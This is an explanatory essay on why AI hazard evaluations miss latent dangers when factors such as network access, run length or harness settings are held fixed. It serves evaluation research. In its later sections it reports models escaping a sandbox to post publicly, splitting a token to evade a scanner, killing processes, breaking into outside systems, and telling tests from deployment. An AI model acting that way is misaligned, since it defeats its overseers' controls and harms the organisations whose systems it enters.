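# How evaluations miss latent model hazards that test inputs never exercise

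## What a hazard evaluation observes and what it holds fixed

An AI evaluation is a set of tests run on a model, the trained program behind a chatbot or automated assistant, to learn what it does. Many evaluations measure usefulness, such as whether the model can solve mathematics problems or write working code. A hazard evaluation tests for hazards, which are capabilities or tendencies that could lead to harm, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or a habit of deleting files that nobody asked the model to touch. Developers run hazard evaluations before they release a model, and outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation METR run their own.

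If the evaluators find nothing, the model may be safe, or it may have a latent hazard that appears only under conditions the tests did not present, such as when the model has a tool that the testers had switched off, or late in a run much longer than any they tried. The test records can look identical in the two cases. Telling them apart requires information that the results do not contain about which conditions the evaluators varied, which they held fixed, and how both compare with the conditions of real use.

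### Ability and tendency

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides this kind of testing in two. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as exploit security flaws or deceive a person. An alignment evaluation tests the model's propensity to use such abilities for harm. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do.

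OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 family (the safety document published with the models) includes findings about both capability and propensity. OpenAI tested what the models could do and reported that two of them could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by themselves. It also reported a propensity: in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. That propensity would matter even in a model that could not hack.

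Capability and propensity call for different mathematics. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard model of ability in educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply failure gives way to success, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can do as much damage as too little, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

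P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band in which the model does well, and A scales the peak to 1. One example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless model chooses the 1% chance of $500, and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10.

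Romero-Alvarado and colleagues caution that a task that requires an unbiased choice is different from a task whose outcome the bias cannot affect. A severely biased model could get a perfect score on any number of tasks of the second kind, and that score would provide no evidence about the bias.

A model also needs an opportunity to cause harm. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its summary of the European Union's code of practice for AI that providers must consider propensities and "affordances" as well as capabilities. Affordances are roughly what the setting allows a model to do. A model may have the capability and propensity to attack a server but not do so in a test environment that isn't connected to one.

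### What the testers vary and what stays put

A factor is any feature of the input, the tools, the setting or the run that can vary. Examples include language, network access, the length of a run and the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's output is. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, group many of these factors under operational context, which covers whether the tester uses a raw programming interface or a finished assistant, the configuration settings, the auxiliary tools, the budget of text or queries, and the hardware. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds users, permissions and incentives, which benchmarks may also leave out.

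Every test run must fix each factor, such as temperature or network access, at some value. Evaluators typically vary a few factors on purpose, mainly the test questions. The rest stay the same across runs, sometimes at values someone chose carefully and sometimes at the defaults.

What this does to a score is easiest to see in an equation. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, write a model's score φ on test item i as

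φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

The first term is the ability the evaluator wants to measure. The next three are systematic shifts that come from the phrasing of the item (x), settings such as temperature (h) and the surrounding context (c). The dots stand for further influences of the same kind, and ε is random noise. Jo and Wilson focus mainly on cases where phrasing, settings or context differ between evaluations, since the shifts then distort the estimate of ability. But a constant context also causes a problem, because g(c) then adds the same amount to every score and no analysis of the scores can separate it from θ. An evaluator who keeps the network off throughout has measured the model only under that condition, but the score can't be distinguished from one that applies to the model in general.

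Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the harm rate measured in red-teaming, where testers play the part of attackers, depends on the model, the method of provoking harm, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and how the testers drew their sample. The rate can therefore change even when the model stays the same.

### From test runs to a claim about deployment

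An exposure is one test run in which a factor takes a given value, so 1,000 runs in English give 1,000 exposures to English and none to French. The test distribution is how often each combination of factor values occurs in the evaluation, and the deployment distribution is how often each occurs in real use. Nobody observes deployment before release, so any claim about it based on tests is an inference from the test distribution to the deployment distribution. According to Kaur, this inference requires enough runs to detect the harm, test inputs that represent deployment, and a pass that reflects something more general than the model's behavior on the particular prompts tested.

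In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,150 outputs. The company extrapolated this from conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, so the estimate assumes that people will have much the same mix of conversations with the new model. That seems reasonable for harassment in ordinary chat. The assumption would be weaker, however precise the estimate, for a model that had new tools and attracted new uses.

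Sometimes the test and deployment distributions differ by design. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI built a set of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Tests that are harder than ordinary use, like these, can make a model look worse than it is, while other mismatches can make it look better.

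Evaluators also apply results from one setting to another. OpenAI generally treated the safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model with extra computation running in parallel, and it tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially change the risk. A reader may doubt that judgement but can see which factor it concerns. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a case where the relevant factors were not clear. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and this one argued that a Google DeepMind model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme against its developers. External reviewers objected in a counter-case that the tests measured behaviour in specific tasks, whereas the claim was about the absence of an ability. It was also unclear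 what tools and accumulated context the model might have in deployment.

Kaur compared test inputs from two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure based on word frequencies, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and only 0.057 to the real queries. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the real queries came from ordinary users and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare. The benchmarks might resemble real attacks quite closely.

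### What a harmful run proves and what a clean record leaves open

A single success at a task shows that a model can do it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe this as a lower bound, since a model that has broken into a test system can do at least that much. The same logic applies to tendencies. If an agent takes a harmful action in one run and the scoring is correct, the hazard exists. How often the action would occur in deployment depends on how often the conditions of that run come up.

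A null result, in which no run showed the hazard, gives only a lower bound of zero on the rate of harm, which was known before testing. People want an upper bound, but that requires knowing that no untested condition would have changed the outcome. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which one did. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of buffer overflow vulnerabilities. Another group then put the same model inside different scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and structures its work, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it had several. The model is now old, but the example still shows how one factor, here the scaffolding, can hide an ability that a model already has.

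Propensities are even harder to evaluate. Shevlane and colleagues observe that a model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is no evidence of how it would behave if it had a genuine opportunity to prevent it. Testers can stage such opportunities, known as honeypots, but according to Barnett and Thiergart, these can only expose bad behaviour, not establish good behaviour. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real deployment. Whether a model is being tested is therefore another factor to consider, and it is the same in every test.

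Kaur states the general problem formally. Let Q be the test distribution, P the deployment distribution and h an indicator that equals 1 when a run does harm. Runs drawn from Q can bound the average of h under Q, but not under P. Suppose all the harm lies in a region A of the possible inputs and settings, and A makes up almost none of Q but almost all of P. The tests would nearly always find no harm, yet deployment could be harmful nearly all the time. To rule this out, an evaluator needs what Kaur calls a linking assumption, a reason to think that the two distributions are alike in the respects that matter.

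Null results are still useful evidence, and Kaur argues against people who conclude that they are worthless. If a model did harm in 1% of runs of the tested kind, 520 independent prompts would produce no harm only about one time in 200. Such a record therefore gives good grounds to believe that the rate under those conditions is below 1%. Barnett and Thiergart sound more pessimistic, since they hold that a failure to elicit a capability is not in itself strong evidence that the capability is absent. But they are mostly asking about other conditions, such as better scaffolding, further training, or a more determined attacker. The two positions are compatible if evaluators state which conditions each null result covers. OpenAI made a similar correction to its Astra card six days after publication, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

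### An invented example: language and network access

In an invented example, a developer tests an agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer. The testers run it 500 times in English and 500 times in French, always with network access off. They don't know that the agent takes a harmful action in 8% of runs when network access is on and in none when it is off. Language makes no difference in either condition.

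| Language | Network | Test runs | Harmful runs observed | True rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | off | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| French | off | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| English | on | 0 | no data | 8% |
| French | on | 0 | no data | 8% |

The tests correctly record no harm. The developer then releases the agent to customers, who have the network on in half of their runs. The rate of harm in deployment is 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 8% = 4%, whatever the mix of languages, or about 400 harmful runs in 10,000.

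The rate was 0 out of 500 in both French and English, so the estimated difference between the languages is zero. The rate was also 0 out of 1,000 with the network off, but no test had it on, so the data give no estimate of the effect of network access. Yet someone summarizing whether the tests detected an effect of each factor would write "no" for both.

| Factor | Comparison in the data | Estimated effect | Possible summary entry |
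|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0 of 500 against 0 of 500 | zero | "no effect found" |
| Network access | 0 of 1,000 against no runs | none available | "no effect found" |

Suppose a second agent is harmless whether the network is on or off. Like the harmful agent, it would be certain to pass all 1,000 tests, so the results give no evidence about which of the two was tested. More runs with the network off would not help. If the testers had switched the network on for just 100 of the runs, the harmful agent would have had only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of getting through those 100 without a harmful action.

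The entry for language also needs a qualification, because its estimate of zero comes entirely from runs with the network off. An agent that did harm in 16% of English runs and no French runs with the network on would have left the same 1,000 clean records. Language is irrelevant in both conditions in this example, but the tests support that conclusion only for runs with the network off.

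## Potential influence and realised influence

In the invented example, network access could raise the agent's rate of harm from 0% to 8%, but it made no difference in the tests because the testers never switched it on. A factor's potential influence is how much the outcome could change if the factor varied across the values it could plausibly take in deployment. Its realised influence is how much of the outcome's variation it accounts for under a given distribution, such as the test distribution. Biologists and philosophers of biology had already argued over much the same distinction about genes.

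### Fruit flies and the choice of population

An organism's traits depend on its genes and on much other machinery in its cells, all of it necessary. Biologists tend to say that a gene causes a trait and to treat the rest as background. The philosopher John Stuart Mill asked what could justify singling out one necessary cause, apart from the interests of the person choosing it. Waters (2007) tries to answer this question in *Causes that Make a Difference*.

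Waters starts from James Woodward's account of causation. Roughly, one variable causes another if, over some range of values, changing the first changes the second in a regular way. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, until the force is so great that the relation breaks down. By this standard, many things cause a fly's eye colour, and Waters calls them potential difference makers. An actual difference maker is one that varied in a particular population and whose variation explains the differences found there. In the classical fruit-fly experiments, the flies' eye colours differed, and of all the potential difference makers, only one gene varied from fly to fly. Waters concludes that this gene was the actual difference maker, and that this is a fact about the flies that does not depend on what anyone finds interesting.

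Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, accepts most of this. He agrees that once someone has picked a population and a difference to explain, it is a matter of fact which cause made the difference. But he objects that picking the population partly determines the cause as well as the effect. Suppose eye colour also depends on whether some protein is available. Every fly in the experiment had the protein, so it could not be an actual difference maker there. It could be one in a population where some flies lacked it, even though eyes would develop by the same process.

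This damages Waters's case, because he wanted to show that genes have a special standing that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Evaluators aren't defending such a thesis, but they do choose a population, which is the set of test runs. In the invented example, the testers' plan meant that language could affect the results but network access could not. Any list of the factors that affected the results will therefore reflect that plan as well as the model.

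### Why a variance describes one population

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made a related point about statistics in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974; reprinted in the *International Journal of Epidemiology*, 2006). Analysis of variance divides the variation in a trait, such as height, into portions attributed to different sources, such as genes and environment. Lewontin calls this a local analysis because the portions depend on which genes and environments occur in the group studied and how often. The genetic portion may be small because genes hardly affect the trait, or because everyone in the group carries the same versions of genes that affect it strongly. Lewontin says people usually want to know which explanation is correct, but the analysis can't distinguish between them.

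He thought biologists should study the norm of reaction, a table that gives the trait for every combination of genotype and environment. In the invented example, the agent's norm of reaction is the table of true harm rates for every combination of language and network setting.

Lewontin sketches several hypothetical norms of reaction to show how much an analysis of variance can misrepresent them. In one, two genotypes respond to temperature along lines that cross, so neither does better overall. If the population lives mostly at the cool end, the analysis finds a strong effect of genotype and very little interaction with temperature, and neither finding holds over the whole range. In another, the trait barely responds to genes or environment under the conditions the species has usually met, but responds to both outside them. An evaluation that stays close to ordinary use could cover only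 a similar flat region, where every factor looks unimportant.

This leaves open which distribution an analysis should use. *Diversity and its causes*, a later essay on Lewontin's work, mentions a uniform distribution, a distribution that suits the researcher's interests, and a distribution that reflects the population's history. The natural choice for a hazard evaluation is the deployment distribution, or the best available forecast of it.

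### Influence in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, put numbers on the distinction. They were interested in how finely a cause controls its effect, in the way that a dimmer controls a lamp more finely than an on-off switch does. Their measure uses entropy, written H, which is the uncertainty about a variable in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin with two heads has 0. The specificity of a cause C for an effect E is their mutual information:

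I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

This is how much knowing the value of the cause reduces uncertainty about the effect, on average. The hat on C means that someone sets the value from outside rather than just observing it. The difference matters in deployment because customers who switch the network on may also give the agent riskier jobs, in which case a raw association between network access and harm would include the effect of the jobs.

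Griffiths and colleagues show that this quantity isn't well defined without a probability distribution over the values of the cause. There are at least three candidates, which Weber compares in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* With a distribution over every possible value, the quantity measures something like the cause's potential influence, and with the distribution in an actual population, it measures the cause's realised influence. Weber prefers a third option, a distribution over only the relevant possible values.

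One of the test cases is a fruit-fly gene called DSCAM. Cells splice this gene's transcript by cutting out some sections and joining the rest. They can do this in 38,016 ways, each of which can lead to a different protein. If every way is equally likely, splicing has a specificity of log₂ 38,016, or about 15.2 bits. Griffiths and colleagues compared neurons within a fly's brain and assumed that they all have the same DNA, so the DNA sequence gets 0 bits, even though a different sequence could produce a different protein. Network access gets a zero in the invented tests for the same reason. For a class of about 100 vertebrate genes with about 150 splice variants each, splicing got 7.2 bits and DNA got 6.6. The DNA's score was above zero because this comparison included more than one gene.

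Weber criticises both of the other options. Figures from actual populations depend heavily on how common each value is, and Griffiths and colleagues had to assume equal frequencies because they lacked data. For example, a switch has an entropy of 1 bit if it spends half its time in each position, but only about 0.08 bits if it spends 99% of its time in one.

Counting every possible value has the opposite problem, since nothing limits what is possible. A cell builds a protein with the help of molecules that match each "word" of the genetic code to a building block. Weber imagines an intervention that changes these matches after every step, so that the molecules would control the protein as finely as DNA does. Weber calls such possibilities mad and sees no reason for biologists to take them into account.

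Weber would count only values that a "biologically normal" intervention could produce, meaning a change that could also occur naturally with non-negligible probability and that leaves the rest of the organism working normally. Mutations qualify, so DNA can have a large relevant influence even in a brain where it never varies. For splicing, counting possible interventions adds nothing to the variation that actually occurs. Weber argues that if someone altered the cutting enzymes but left the gene alone, the enzymes would no longer recognise the marks that show where to cut, and splicing would stop.

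### Definitions for a model under test

The same ideas carry over to an AI model with little change. Describe a run by its factor values x = (x₁, …, x_d), and let f(x) be the probability that a run with those values does harm. For a factor j, let x₋ⱼ stand for the values of all the other factors. The potential influence of factor j is

PIⱼ = max |f(a, x₋ⱼ) − f(b, x₋ⱼ)|

where the maximum is over all pairs of values a and b for factor j, and all settings of the other factors, that the relevant range allows. It is the largest change in the rate of harm that anyone could produce by moving factor j alone. The test distribution does not appear in the formula.

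The realised influence of factor j under a distribution Q is

RIⱼ(Q) = E_Q[ Var_Q( f(X) | X₋ⱼ ) ]

The total Sobol' index is a standard measure of how much each input matters to a function. For factor j, it is the variance of the harm rate as j takes the values that Q gives it with the other factors held fixed, averaged over the other factors' settings, weighted by how often each occurs. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) gives this expression. Dividing it by the overall variance of f turns it into a proportion.

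The index is "total" because it includes the factor's effects in combination with others. A measure of how well each factor predicts the outcome by itself can miss a factor completely. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, give an example in which the outcome is the product of two independent quantities, plus noise. Each quantity averages zero, so knowing only one doesn't improve the prediction, even though the outcome depends on both.

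A factor that never varies has zero realised influence, and the proof takes two lines:

1. If factor j equals c in every run of Q, then f(X) = f(c, X₋ⱼ), which is a single number for any given setting of the other factors.
2. A single number has zero variance, so RIⱼ(Q) is an average of zeros, whatever the function f may be.

Mutual information behaves in the same way, because it can't exceed the entropy of the factor, and a constant has no entropy.

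In the network example, f is 0.08 with the network on and 0 with it off, so the potential influence of network access is 0.08. Its realised influence is 0 in the tests, by the proof, but above 0 in deployment, although the model is the same. The mean rate in deployment is 0.04, and both conditions lie 0.04 away from it, so the variance is 0.04² = 0.0016. The uncertainty about whether a deployment run does harm is 0.242 bits. Knowing whether the network is on reduces this to an average of 0.201 bits (0.402 with it on and 0 with it off), so the mutual information is about 0.041 bits, compared with 0 in the tests.

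Other mixes of runs give other values.

| Share of runs with network on | Rate of harm | Realised influence (variance) | Mutual information (bits) | Potential influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the tests) | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.8% | 0.0006 | 0.027 | 0.08 |
| 50% (deployment) | 4% | 0.0016 | 0.041 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 7.2% | 0.0006 | 0.011 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 8% | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

The last row shows why realised influence should not be treated as a measure of danger. If every customer keeps the network on, network access accounts for none of the variation in deployment, yet 8% of runs do harm. Neither the test records nor the deployment records of such a product would show any variation with network access on their own, so the evidence would lie in the difference between the two.

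A realised influence above zero gives a positive lower bound on potential influence. A quantity that stays within an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4, so RIⱼ(Q) is at most PIⱼ²/4 as long as Q stays within the relevant range. PIⱼ is therefore at least 2√RIⱼ(Q). In deployment this bound is 2√0.0016 = 0.08, which happens to equal the actual potential influence. In the tests the bound is 0, which is uninformative because potential influence is never negative.

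The formula can understate influence when factors vary together. Suppose that every deployment run with the network on is long and every run with it off is short. The network setting never varies for a given run length, and run length never varies for a given network setting, so both have zero realised influence even though the harm rate differs between the two kinds of run. For such cases, Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, recommend the Shapley value, which economists devised to divide a team's earnings among its members. It adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes when added. Two factors that determine each other get equal values, so here the network and run length would get 0.0008 each. This is a sensible way to divide the influence between them, but the data still can't show which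 of the two causes the harm.

### When each factor varies but a combination is missing

Varying every factor isn't always enough, though it would have exposed the agent in the example.

One reason evaluations miss latent hazards is masking, where one factor's effect is hidden because another factor is held at a value that blocks it. Mase and colleagues illustrate this interaction with measles. They suppose that an unimmunised person who is exposed to the disease has a 90% chance of catching it, an immunised person has a 3% chance, and nobody catches it without exposure. In a town that measles never reaches, immunity has no realised influence, even if half of the residents are vaccinated. Its potential influence is still 0.87, because it would lower an exposed person's chance of infection from 90% to 3%.

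One variant of the invented agent does harm only in English with the network on, in 16% of those runs. Language also had zero realised influence in the tests of this variant, but its realised influence is 0.0032 if deployment has equal numbers of runs in all four combinations of language and network setting.

In that variant a single factor, the network, never moved. A third example from Mase and colleagues is more troublesome, because in it every factor moves. They consider three inputs that can each be 0 or 1, and the function

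f(x) = x₁ · x₂ · (1 − x₃)

which equals 1 at (1, 1, 0) and 0 everywhere else. They then suppose that (1, 1, 0) is impossible and the other seven combinations are equally common. To give the inputs a meaning for an AI agent, let x₁ be network access, x₂ a long run and x₃ a requirement that a person approve each action. The agent does harm only with the network on, in a long run, and with nobody approving.

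| Network (x₁) | Long run (x₂) | Approval (x₃) | Among the seven? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | 0 |

Testers who ran the seven available combinations could truthfully report that they had tried both values of every factor and every pair of values from different factors. For example, they would have tried the network on in a long run and on without approval. They would have seen no harm, so the realised influence of each factor would be zero. If all eight combinations were equally common, each factor's realised influence would be 1/16, because harm depends on that factor in one quarter of the settings of the other two, where harm has a variance of 1/4. The potential influence of each factor is 1 if the relevant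 range includes the eighth combination.

Using a different measure of importance doesn't help. Shapley values are never negative and add up to the total variance of the outcome, which is zero across the seven combinations, so every factor gets zero. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen define structural importance, a yes-or-no measure of whether the expected outcome depends on a factor. They assess it only over the combinations that can occur under the chosen distribution, so no factor has it on the seven combinations. No calculation from these results can reveal the harm without a run of the missing combination. Some test designs aim to reach such combinations systematically.

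Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) do treat a zero index as grounds for discarding an input in *Meta-ANOVA*, a method for building a simpler version of a complicated model. They argue that a function doesn't depend on an input if changing it makes no difference at any setting of the others. But they compute the index by drawing the input's values independently of the others' and running the model on each new combination. With the seven combinations above, this procedure would eventually pair a network that is on with a long, unapproved run, and the harm would appear. An evaluator can copy the procedure only by running more tests. Even then, the index would be zero for any factor that had the same value throughout, because there would be no second value to draw.

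Mase and colleagues object to this kind of recombination because it can produce people who finished school before they were born or who live in both Idaho and Los Angeles County, and a model's predictions for such people may be meaningless. They also cite an attack in which an algorithm that treated real people unfairly passed an audit because it behaved well on the artificial combinations the auditing method had created. Their own method therefore uses only observed combinations.

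Their objection is sound where the missing combinations are impossible. Suppose the agent's software always requires approval in long runs with the network on. Then (1, 1, 0) can't occur in deployment, and zero is the right answer for all three factors. If the software has no such rule and the testers never tried that combination, the zero reflects a gap in the tests. To find out which case applies, the evaluator has to check how the product works and whether a customer or a later update could remove the rule.

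### Which values belong in the relevant range

Potential influence is useless for distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones if it is measured over every possible prompt. For almost any behaviour, there is probably a prompt that would make a language model do it. For example, a user can write out a dangerous command and ask the model to repeat it. The wording of the prompt would therefore have a potential influence close to 1 on nearly any outcome, in safe and unsafe models alike.

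Weber faces the same problem with mad possibilities, and the remedy is again to restrict the range of changes considered. He wrote his two conditions for cells, but they are a reasonable first draft for AI models. The first, that a change could come about naturally with some non-negligible probability, fits factors such as network access, language and run length, which vary in ordinary use. It fits attackers badly, because they look for rare inputs on purpose. A string that no ordinary user would type may be in wide use a day after somebody publishes it. Where attackers are a concern, a better guide is how much skill and effort finding the input would take.

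The second condition, that the rest of the system goes on working normally, rules out changes that amount to testing something else, such as editing the model's answers after it has written them. Whether further training falls within the range depends on how the model is released. Retraining by customers is outside the range if they can reach the model only through the developer's own service and can't retrain it there. If anyone can download the model and retrain it, retraining is part of how people will use it, so it is within the range.

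Any such restriction brings back Northcott's objection. A developer who leaves long, unsupervised runs out of the relevant range ensures that those runs have no potential influence, just as the fly experimenters ensured that the protein made no actual difference. Griffiths and colleagues insisted, and Weber agrees, that biologists must apply the same standard of relevance to genes and to everything else in the cell, or the comparison would favour one side from the start. Evaluators could follow a similar rule. An evaluation applies two standards of plausibility if it allows for elaborate prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards but leaves out a setting that any customer can switch on from a menu.

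People who apply a fair standard can still disagree about the range, and their choice affects a factor's potential influence. Widening the range can raise that influence but never lower it, so a claim that it is small means little unless the range is stated. For the invented agent, potential influence is 0.08 if the range includes runs with the network on and 0 if it does not. The right figure depends on what customers will be able to do with the product, which no test of the agent can settle.

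## How factors come to be held constant in hazard evaluations

The testers in the invented example never switched the network on, for no stated reason. Real evaluators usually have a reason for holding a condition constant, often a good one, such as cost or the danger of giving a capable model access to other people's computers. They still miss the hazard, and the way to expose it depends on why they held the condition constant.

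### The harness sets the terms of every run

The harness is the software that runs a test. It gives the model its task, tools, permissions and system prompt (standing instructions that come before any user input), and it ends the run when the model reaches a limit on turns, text or time. Evaluators fix these settings so they can compare scores across models, and they keep runs short because long ones cost more and take longer to review. The results therefore omit any hazard that appears only with another tool, looser permissions or a longer run.

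A simple model of run length gives an idea of how much can disappear. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, treats a run as a series of attempts. At each attempt the agent may finish the task properly, stop safely or do something outside its permitted scope. Otherwise it tries again until the budget runs out. If the chances are the same at every attempt, the probability that the agent oversteps within K attempts is

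F(K) = (e/h) · [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

where e is the chance of overstepping at any one attempt and h is the chance that the run ends at that attempt for any reason. Suppose e is 0.1% and h is 1%.

| Attempts allowed (K) | Chance that the agent oversteps |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 6.3% |
| 500 | 9.9% |

With these numbers, an evaluator who did 100 runs of ten attempts each would see no violations 38% of the time. An evaluator who allowed 500 attempts per run would almost certainly see several. The formula also assumes that the hundredth attempt is no more dangerous than the first. If the agent starts committing violations only after its hundredth attempt, no number of ten-attempt runs will reveal them.

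Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, can matter as much. In 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation set up an unauthorised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Bouke's reading of a graph in OpenAI's technical report, almost no agents joined the board at the three lowest reasoning effort settings, while about 7% joined at the highest.

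The choice of tasks mattered too. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Bouke calculated that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Some of that gap may exist because agents make more attempts at tasks they can't finish, and OpenAI's figures don't allow a comparison per attempt. Still, an evaluator who used only solvable tasks at low effort would probably have seen very little of this.

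### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a hazard that the company's tests seem to have missed because of run length. OpenAI had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods, and it had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI ran its usual pre-deployment evaluations and then allowed limited internal use under monitoring. That use revealed failures that the evaluations had not caught.

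OpenAI does not list the settings of those evaluations, but it warns that evaluations designed for shorter runs may miss what a persistent model does. This suggests that the tests kept runs short, which limited how many times the model could retry after hitting an obstacle.

One failure came during the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which tell entrants to post to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its sandbox, which was meant to keep it away from outside systems, blocked this. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then posted its work publicly.

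In another task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the servers behind the evaluation. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works much like a password. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and rebuilt the token while its program was running, so that the whole string never appeared in one place. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A reviewer looking at these steps one at a time might have approved each of them.

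OpenAI paused access and built new adversarial evaluations from the failures it had seen. It argues that evaluations should match real use in run length as well as content. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and trained the model to do better. It then added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which failed only because it timed out.

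OpenAI restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, but it gives no rates for before or after. Replaying known failures also gives only weak evidence about unknown ones. The case doesn't isolate the effect of run length, because the new model was more persistent than its predecessors and better at finding flaws, and OpenAI reports no comparison of the same model over short and long runs. Run length is the most likely explanation for what the tests missed, but the model's skill may have played a part.

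### Environments in which the harm cannot happen

A structural zero is a count of zero that occurs because the test made the outcome impossible. Evaluators often create one on purpose. To test whether an agent would delete a hospital's records without risking real ones, they might give it dummy files, block the deletion tool, or ask it to describe what it would do. If they then count only completed harm, the hazard won't appear in the results, even if the agent repeatedly tried to delete the records.

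Bouke expresses this as a product:

e = a · b

Here a is the chance that the agent attempts something outside its scope, and b is the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. If b is 0, e is 0 whatever a is. In one study that Bouke cites, agents with tools committed violations in up to 85% of runs, while agents that could only write text committed none. Another study recorded attempts separately from successes. Agents tried a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3, so an evaluator would have reported a rate of 12% by counting successes or 92% by counting attempts.

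Structural zeros may also explain an apparent conflict between findings on reasoning effort. A study of 840 runs found no unauthorised tool calls at either low or maximal effort, whereas participation in OpenAI's unauthorised message board rose with effort. Bouke interprets the first result as the effect of a harness that blocked the prohibited tools, so that no violation could succeed. The agents in that study probed the rules more often at maximal effort, but a count of successful violations omits these probes.

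A measured harm rate of zero is much more informative if the harm remained possible. In an experiment Bouke describes, agents exceeded their authority in 62% of runs after the statement of what they were authorised to do had become degraded. When the researchers restored the original statement, the rate fell to 0%, although the tools that could do the harm still worked.

Evaluations can miss good behaviour in the same way. In one evaluation, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task, but the abort command didn't work because of a misconfiguration. The model tried seven more times. Anyone who counted only successful stops would have concluded that it never stopped.

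Evaluators can also be wrong about what their environment rules out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. In each, the prompt described the model's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in a search of about 141,000 transcripts. It later found the fourth among transcripts with internet access that the search had missed. A much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

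The test data therefore included runs that the evaluators had recorded as having no network when the network was live. Bouke's audit of 22 incidents suggests that this kind of access matters, since 19 involved open outbound access, alone or with another weakness.

### Factors that change together

When two factors change together in every run, as network access and run length did in an earlier example, their effects can't be separated. Evaluators often change factors together for convenience or because the combination corresponds to something real. For example, a test of maximum capability may turn on every tool and remove every safeguard, while a test of the finished product has fewer tools and all the safeguards. Comparing the two tests gives only the combined effect of the tools and safeguards.

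Neither test would show a hazard that arises only in a mixed combination of tools and safeguards. For example, an agent with all its tools and all its safeguards might still do harm, perhaps because the safeguards were designed for a product with fewer tools.

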